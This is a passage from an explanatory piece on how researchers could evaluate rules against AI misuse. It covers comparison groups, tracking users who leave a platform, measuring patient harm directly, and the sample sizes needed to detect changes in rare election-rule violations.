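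A comparison group would help rule out other causes. For a rule on medical summaries, researchers might use firms that rely on the same model for legal summaries. For sexual images, they could compare abuse inside and outside the EU. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, but asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of the ones it had.

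The study would then have to follow the users who leave, at least by surveying them or watching the forums where they gather. It should also measure harm directly where possible. For the records firm, that means counting the wrong doses that reach patients, since a clinician could satisfy the rule without protecting patients by approving every page unread.

Some kinds of misuse are too rare for outsiders to study this way. For example, violations of Anthropic's election rules turned up in about one conversation in 50,000. If a rule change halved that rate, researchers would need about 2.3 million conversations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Only the provider, or a regulator that can demand its records, could get that many.
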